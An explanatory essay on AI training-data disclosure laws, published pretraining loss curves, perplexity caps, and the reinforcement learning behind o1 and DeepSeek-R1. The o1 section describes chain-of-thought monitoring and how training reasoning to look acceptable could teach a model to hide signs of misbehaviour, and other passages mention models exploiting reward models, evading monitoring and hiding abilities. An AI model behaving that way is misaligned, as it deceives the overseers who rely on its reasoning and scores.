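Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that an exhaustive search had found five public summaries of training content by January 12, 2026. None came from OpenAI or Google, though both had released major models after the duty to publish summaries began and had signed a code of practice that repeats it. Google dated its summary for Gemini 3 Pro July 2, 2026, about seven months after the model's release. OpenAI dated its *Public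 Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, a few days before fines became possible. OpenAI had its summary for GPT-6 Astra ready on September 2, the day before the model reached the European market.

Large developers published almost nothing in eleven months under the legal duty alone, then published summaries within weeks as enforcement approached. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of enforcement is what makes them disclose. It also shows that the summaries were not especially difficult to produce.

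#### What the three companies wrote

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
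| Domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent and research repositories | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org | Educational, government, legal and research sites |
| Crawler | GPTBot, which follows robots.txt | ClaudeBot, which follows robots.txt "where appropriate" | A link to Google's list; common crawlers follow robots.txt |
| Latest data | August 2026 | July 2026 | January 2025 |
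| Customers' data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Conversations and coding sessions, with permission or as feedback | From Google products, such as chats in the Gemini apps |
| AI models that generated training data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models | Kinds of model, including unreleased Anthropic ones | The Gemini 3 family, and internal models |
| Other sources | Work by professionals and vendors | "Acquired physical texts", staff use of internal models | Data from Google's operations and workforce |

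Some of this information is new. OpenAI ticked the top bands for images, audio and video, which means it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also named the older models that generated some of the training data. The companies also explain how website owners can keep their pages out of future training. Google offers a setting called Google-Extended, which controls whether Google may train Gemini on pages it has crawled.

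The summaries give little detail about sources. OpenAI and Anthropic name only one dataset, Common Crawl, and don't state which editions they used. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had given both the years its Common Crawl data covered, 2016 to 2019, and the data's share of training, 60%. None of the three companies lists any website domains. Anthropic comes closest by mentioning .com, .org and .net, which rules out very little of the web.

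OpenAI gives the period of its crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so it must be counting pages that someone else collected. Anthropic's "acquired physical texts" is an odd phrase to readers who don't know the Bartz case, in which the court described how the company bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The ruling describes that part of Claude's training data in far more detail than the summary does.

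OpenAI states that its summary applies to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, and Google's summary covers a family of at least eight models. Readers can't tell from either summary what data a later version added.

#### Grades and missing summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the Blankvoort paper's three authors work, grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. When enforcement began, it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that the documents were very hard to find and full of phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether a company did something or only could have. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly taking its users' comments to train Claude, but readers could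 not tell from Anthropic's summaries whether the company had crawled Reddit.

By early December 2026 the lab's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. These are some of its grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
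| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small developers earned the top grades, so the form is not too burdensome for a company with billions in revenue. But Pleias and the Swiss project set out to train on openly available data whose use they could defend, and developers with nothing to fear from listing their sources will find it easier to do so.

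The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 24 of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This count is preliminary and probably a little too high. It includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, which Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family covers by name. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needs its own summary depends on how much it differs from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

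The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including those that had not published the form, how they comply with copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. It can ultimately fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

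The missing domain names matter to the people the law was meant to help. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian publisher is suing over Google's use of its news articles in Gemini. The questions before the EU's highest court include whether training on articles is lawful. In his advisory opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed that the court reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). A list of crawled domains could have given the publisher evidence about training, or shown it that it had no case.

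### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that people in California can use and that the developer has released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics. These topics, listed in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

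On paper, some of California's questions go further than the European ones. Providers must say whether they have licences under the European template, while in California they must describe the sources or owners of the datasets. But California requires only a "high-level" description, which removes much of the difference. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together and gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens", which is vaguer than the European band. It lists the same kinds of source as the GPT-5 card, plus synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. Anthropic's document is longer and covers the topics in order, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company had identified specific datasets, and expected other developers to copy their approach. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data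 disclosure AI-generated?*, thought the style of Anthropic's document suggested that Claude had written it, and took this as a sign that the company was not taking the law seriously. However, style is weak evidence of authorship, and a document written by Claude could still be accurate.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that both laws cover what is in a dataset but leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. Meta's papers partly support this objection, since a list of sources would not have told readers that Meta used Llama 2 to help select web pages for Llama 3's training data. But the Llama 3 paper also shows that a developer can describe its filters at length without telling copyright owners whose text went through them.

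xAI sued on December 29, 2025, to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general facts about a product, which help people to compare systems and work out where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified one specific secret it would have to reveal.

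In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win. Any company making the trade-secret argument faces a similar problem, because it can hardly prove in public that a list of sources is valuable without revealing something about the list. xAI appealed, and at the hearing on November 18 Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand such information would end. The appeals court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remains in force.

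## Pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, four days after the hearing on California's law, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own figures on December 4. Research papers commonly included loss in 2020, but the leading closed developers stopped publishing it for their main models after the GPT-4 report.

### What loss measures

Before each token of a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that does come next, its error there is −log p. The error is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Loss is the average of these errors over a whole text, and perplexity is its exponential:

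loss = average of −log p(next token)

perplexity = e^loss

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its error depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

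Developers measure loss on text held out of the training data. Loss falls if the model gets bigger, if it trains on more or better text, or if the training method improves, so a single value doesn't show how much each of these contributed. For example, the formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicts the same loss for a model of 200 billion parameters trained on about 840 billion tokens, though training that model takes 1.7 times the compute. A reader who sees only the loss can't tell these models apart. But if the developer's next model has a lower loss on the same text, the reader knows that something in its pretraining has improved.

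Test scores measure pretraining less well than loss does, because later training also raises them and because good models eventually answer nearly every question correctly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks loss has remained a remarkably good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### What the GPT-4 chart hid

The GPT-3 paper plots loss against training compute, and its appendix gives each model's compute in absolute units. Other developers could therefore see roughly how much OpenAI's models improved with more compute.

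For the GPT-4 report, OpenAI fitted a curve to the final losses of much smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve has the form

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is a negative exponent and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it. Such forecasts have a practical use, since a developer can't afford to tune a run of that size by trial and error. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training set, and chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures.

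The chart's horizontal axis sets GPT-4's compute to 1. If G is the real total and x is a model's compute as a fraction of it, the curve becomes

L = (a × G^b) × x^b + c

Readers can estimate b, c and the quantity in brackets from the chart, but they can't separate a from G. The constant a reflects how efficiently OpenAI turned computation into better predictions, and G is how much computation it used. A less efficient developer could publish the same chart by using more computation, so outsiders who used the chart to estimate GPT-4's size also needed published scaling results.

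OpenAI found GPT-4's skills harder to forecast than its loss. It predicted how often GPT-4 would pass problems from HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions, which left out the 15 hardest problems, were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI wrote that predicting capabilities was important for safety, and hoped that registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

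For the next three and a half years, the release documents for the leading closed models included no comparable curve. Kaplan acknowledged in December 2026 that labs rarely share this kind of data.

### OpenAI's 13 models

Jakub Pachocki, who holds Sutskever's 2023 post as OpenAI's chief scientist, published the new figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They come from testing base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, on a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own codebase.

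*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026), a French account of the post, gives approximate losses for three of the models. The other columns follow from the definition.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Unnamed recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The conversion assumes that the chart uses a natural logarithm, as Raschka says it does. With base 2, the perplexities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be 1.99 and 1.88. The losses are far below the 1.94 that DeepMind's formula predicts for Chinchilla, but we can learn little about the models from this gap because OpenAI tested them on code, which is more predictable than most prose.

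Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He conceded that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, which had been Sutskever's main worry about GPT-4, but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

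Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects early reactions to the post. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using the same compute more efficiently. McCandlish made the same complaint about compute thresholds in December. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

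#### A bend in early 2026

OpenAI's chart showed little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Its system cards had not shown this. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large.

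METR measured the change two days after OpenAI published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The change is real in these data, but the factor of seven is less certain. The steeper line covers only about nine months, and the flatter one averages two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most a little over a year, and then hardly changed. At the flatter line's rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. OpenAI's recent progress therefore looks less unusual compared with the step to GPT-4 than with the years that followed.

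The bend could also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it fits what people already knew about OpenAI, which had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then did several larger training runs on computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw isn't certain that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

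Forecasts depend heavily on whether OpenAI was catching up or research had become faster. Catching up would end once OpenAI had used its backlog of old ideas, while faster research could keep loss falling at the new rate. Two more years of data might settle the question. Knowing the training compute for each model would help sooner, because it would show how much of the drop came from larger runs. Raschka said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

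### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. It tests every model on the same text, so some of the sampling error cancels out when readers compare two models. But a small set can still favour models that happen to be better at the style of code it contains.

Another problem is that loss is an average per token, and OpenAI has changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one version, and GPT-4o used another. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the errors on a passage of 1,000 tokens add up to 910, for a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 longer tokens, and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the loss becomes 0.96. This apparent decline in performance is larger than two years of progress at the 2022–2025 rate. A change to longer tokens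 could therefore have hidden some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain the fall in loss in 2026, which would require a change to shorter tokens.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, raised a concern more relevant to 2026. He suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of how OpenAI had measured it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites Ord's criticism that recent models' training focuses more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

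Patel and Han (2026) had already avoided loss for a similar reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they compared models trained on different public datasets. Loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair comparison, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, even though the results were noisier.

Ivanov's own results are more reassuring. He measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, using only text newer than the models' knowledge cut-offs and correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. But each of his sets combined three datasets, while OpenAI's chart relies on a single small one, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. His test also compares models from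 many developers, so it can't rule out that OpenAI added a lot of code to its training data in early 2026, just when the curve bends. OpenAI could answer Ord's criticism by publishing a second curve measured on ordinary prose.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss possible on this text, the equivalent of c in the GPT-4 formula. If that minimum is 0.6, the model at 0.76 has removed about half of GPT-4's avoidable error, but if it is 0.2, the model has removed only about a fifth. According to Aubard, Pachocki extrapolates to losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what abilities a model would have at those losses.

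### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to models the company had not released. Kaplan presented it as a response to Pachocki's curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, explains that readers can't compare the two companies' values because each company tests on its own code. For example, if Anthropic's code is more repetitive than OpenAI's, an equally good model will have a lower loss on it.

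Kaplan thinks readers can compare the slopes. Even this comparison is only rough, because the same improvement in a model can change the loss by different amounts on different text. Comparing the timing of any change in slope is safer, because the timing depends less on the choice of text.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The table, from oaoage, compares loss with the AECI, an index of overall capability.

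| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator who saw only pretraining losses would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

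Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Post-training and other advances outside pretraining therefore accounted for about half of that improvement, with a range from 35% to 75%, so a cap could slow progress by about half at most. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap led developers to focus entirely on the stages it did not cover.

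Kaplan's next objection is that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or how they format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to some test tokens. Because −log 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch this trick easily, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had switched to an unusual tokenizer or started training models to predict several tokens at once.

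Kaplan also fears that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica, drawing on the same article, adds that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because if developers kept discovering improvements that the cap stopped them from using, anyone who stole those methods, or any company that broke the agreement, could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because they think it would gain time and developers could amend the standard later.

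Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others.

Any limit based on loss would require much more disclosure than the loss itself. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to check for manipulation, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. OpenAI withheld details of the algorithms and datasets for GPT-4. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test set, which would at least make different companies' losses comparable.

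### What the curves leave out

The loss curves that developers have published since 2020 differ most in what they plot loss against.

| Publication | Models | Test text | Loss plotted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (2020) | Eight sizes of GPT-3 | Held-out text | Training compute in absolute units |
| GPT-4 report (2023) | GPT-4 and smaller models | OpenAI's code | Compute as a fraction of GPT-4's |
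| OpenAI's post (2026) | 13 base models since GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's code | Date |
| Anthropic's article (2026) | Claude 1 to unreleased models | Anthropic's code | Date |

The 2026 curves cover many more generations of models than the older curves, and they include models that the public can't use. But their horizontal axis shows dates, so readers can't tell whether a developer reached a lower loss by using more compute or by training better. Kaplan's upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is too loose to place any one model on a plot of loss against compute.

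The curves also don't separate the effect of better data from that of better methods. Patel and Han separated the two using public materials. They took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3, so the relative effects of data and recipes could be quite different at the scale of GPT-6.2. Only OpenAI could repeat the experiment with its own datasets and recipes, because it hasn't published them.

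## Reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning in the o1 generation

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gets much of its ability from a stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o answered 9.3% of the 2024 questions correctly and o1 answered 74.4%. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and credited the improvement to reinforcement learning, which trained the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

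Post-training had barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so in 2023 a developer could say little about it without hiding much of what made its model capable. But post-training accounted for most of what was new in o1, so leaving it out of a report would hide much more.

### What there was to disclose

To train a model this way, a developer gives it a problem, has it write several attempts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The choice of problems matters because a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. The reward, which is the rule that scores an attempt, also matters. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explains that developers favour mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. The reward can then be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong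 one, whereas people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better.

Readers would also want to know the number of training steps, the number of attempts per problem and the compute used. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule doesn't cover this stage, since the model also uses compute to write the attempts.

o1's reasoning text gave OpenAI something new to disclose or withhold. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had mostly answered directly, but o1 could write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and this text was the most direct evidence of what its training had produced.

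### What OpenAI published about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and calls the training "highly data-efficient". It doesn't name the algorithm, describe the training problems or the reward, or quantify the data efficiency. Most of its account of training describes what the model learned to do, which was to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing.

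The announcement charts o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used in training and, separately, against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no amounts on them, so readers can't tell how much compute any point represents, or whether this stage of training used a hundredth as much as pretraining or just as much. OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4 had at least shown compute relative to GPT-4's, which was set to 1. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI also wrote that the limits on scaling up this kind of training "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but didn't say what they were.

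OpenAI described o1's testing much more exactly than its training, so a competitor could copy only the test procedure. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for a programming olympiad. It reported that this version scored 213 points under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, 156 when submissions were picked at random, and 362 when 10,000 submissions were allowed.

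The o1 system card, finalised in December 2024, is mainly about safety tests. On training, it repeats that the model learned to refine its reasoning and recognise mistakes. It lists the training data as public data (including reasoning data and scientific literature), data from partnerships and datasets that OpenAI made itself.

### Three reasons for hiding the reasoning

OpenAI printed several complete chains of thought in the announcement, including one for a crossword and one for a chemistry calculation. It decided to show users a model-written summary instead of the model's chains of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping open the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

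OpenAI explained only the last of these at length. If the reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI could read it for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model can write freely, because training the reasoning to look acceptable may teach the model to leave out signs of misbehavior. OpenAI therefore said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought, and it did not want to show users the uncorrected text.

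This is a good reason not to polish the reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have shown the raw text with a warning, or given it to researchers, without training on anyone's reaction to it. OpenAI's reason is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the announcement, in which the company reports teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI did not explain how it did this without training compliance into the reasoning.

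Developers objected at once. Customers paid for the hidden tokens as output, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the policy a big step backwards because he wanted to know how the model evaluated his prompts, and key details would now be hidden when he ran complex ones. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other developers from training their models on o1's reasoning.

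OpenAI also enforced the policy. Futurism reported that within days OpenAI emailed users who had tried to get o1 to reveal its reasoning, accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warning that they could lose access. According to 80 Level, Marco Figueroa, who works on AI security at Mozilla, received one of the emails and complained that the warning got in the way of his safety research. OpenAI had cited safety monitoring as a reason to hide the text, but in practice hiding it meant that only OpenAI could do that monitoring.

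### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on mathematics. Anyone could download it and read its reasoning in full. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company described how it had trained the model. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), followed in Nature in September, with a long supplement.

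DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no human examples of reasoning. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers and each gets a reward r. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group, a quantity called the advantage:

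advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula also limits how far one update can change the model and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps.

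The more common algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. DeepSeek found this poorly suited to long reasoning, because a model that often revises its work may later contradict what it first wrote.

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero equally for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. It did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such networks. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

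R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in further stages.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model (R1-Zero) | Reinforcement learning on the pretrained model | 10,400 steps of 512 answers |
| First fine-tuning | Trained the pretrained model on readable versions of R1-Zero's reasoning | "Thousands" of examples |
| First reinforcement learning | Added a reward for keeping to one language | 512 answers per step |
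| Second fine-tuning | Used correct reasoning from the previous stage, plus other writing | 804,745 examples |
| Second reinforcement learning | Added rewards for helpful and harmless answers | 1,700 steps |

DeepSeek used the rewards for helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. In longer runs, the model's reward went up while its performance on programming problems went down.

The supplement also reports that DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible answers, as AlphaGo searches through moves, but neither method worked well enough at scale. Reinforcement learning also failed on its smaller early models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Competitors can use these results to avoid several expensive experiments.

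#### Checking the numbers

DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000 and published the figures needed to check that total. R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours, and making the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000. This excludes earlier experiments on smaller models and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning training therefore added only about 5% to the cost of the base model.

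Another set of numbers is harder to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at 32 questions a step, or about 333,000 questions in total, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes over the data. That implies roughly 208,000 different questions, but the supplement's table lists only 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the table describes. Readers can notice this discrepancy, like the misprints in the GPT-3 paper, only because the numbers were published.

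#### What DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek released the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, and the code for running them, but only a sample of its training data. It described the training problems by type and sometimes by source, such as 5,151 from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but other developers would have to assemble their own set. It said only that the pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books.

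Wan and colleagues group DeepSeek with Meta and Alibaba as relatively opaque developers of open models. The three average 30 out of 100 on an index that also covers data, labour and how people use the models. That score is fair for DeepSeek's disclosure as a whole, but it reflects little of what the company disclosed about the reinforcement learning stage, on which it published far more than OpenAI.

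| Item | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Not named | GRPO, with formula and settings |
| Problems | Not described | Types and counts, with a sample |
| Reward | Not described | Rules for correctness, format and language; models for helpfulness and safety |
| Amount of training | Chart with no values for compute | Steps for most stages, chip-hours and cost |
| Reasoning text | Summary, plus a few complete examples | Shown in full |
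| Parameters | Withheld | Released |

Peer review accounts for some of this. The cost first appeared in the Nature version, and Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also added details about the kinds of data and about safety in response to referees. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, called this a welcome precedent, saying outsiders would otherwise struggle to tell whether such models pose risks. Researchers outside OpenAI could build on R1 in a way they could not build on o1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models so far that year.

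### How reasoning text makes a model easier to copy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A smaller model learns very little about solving a problem from an answer such as "12", but several pages of correct working give it an example to imitate at every token.

DeepSeek measured how well this works using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another by simple imitation, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had made for R1's second fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage each copy got right on four tests.

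| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation also took very little compute. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, three passes take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

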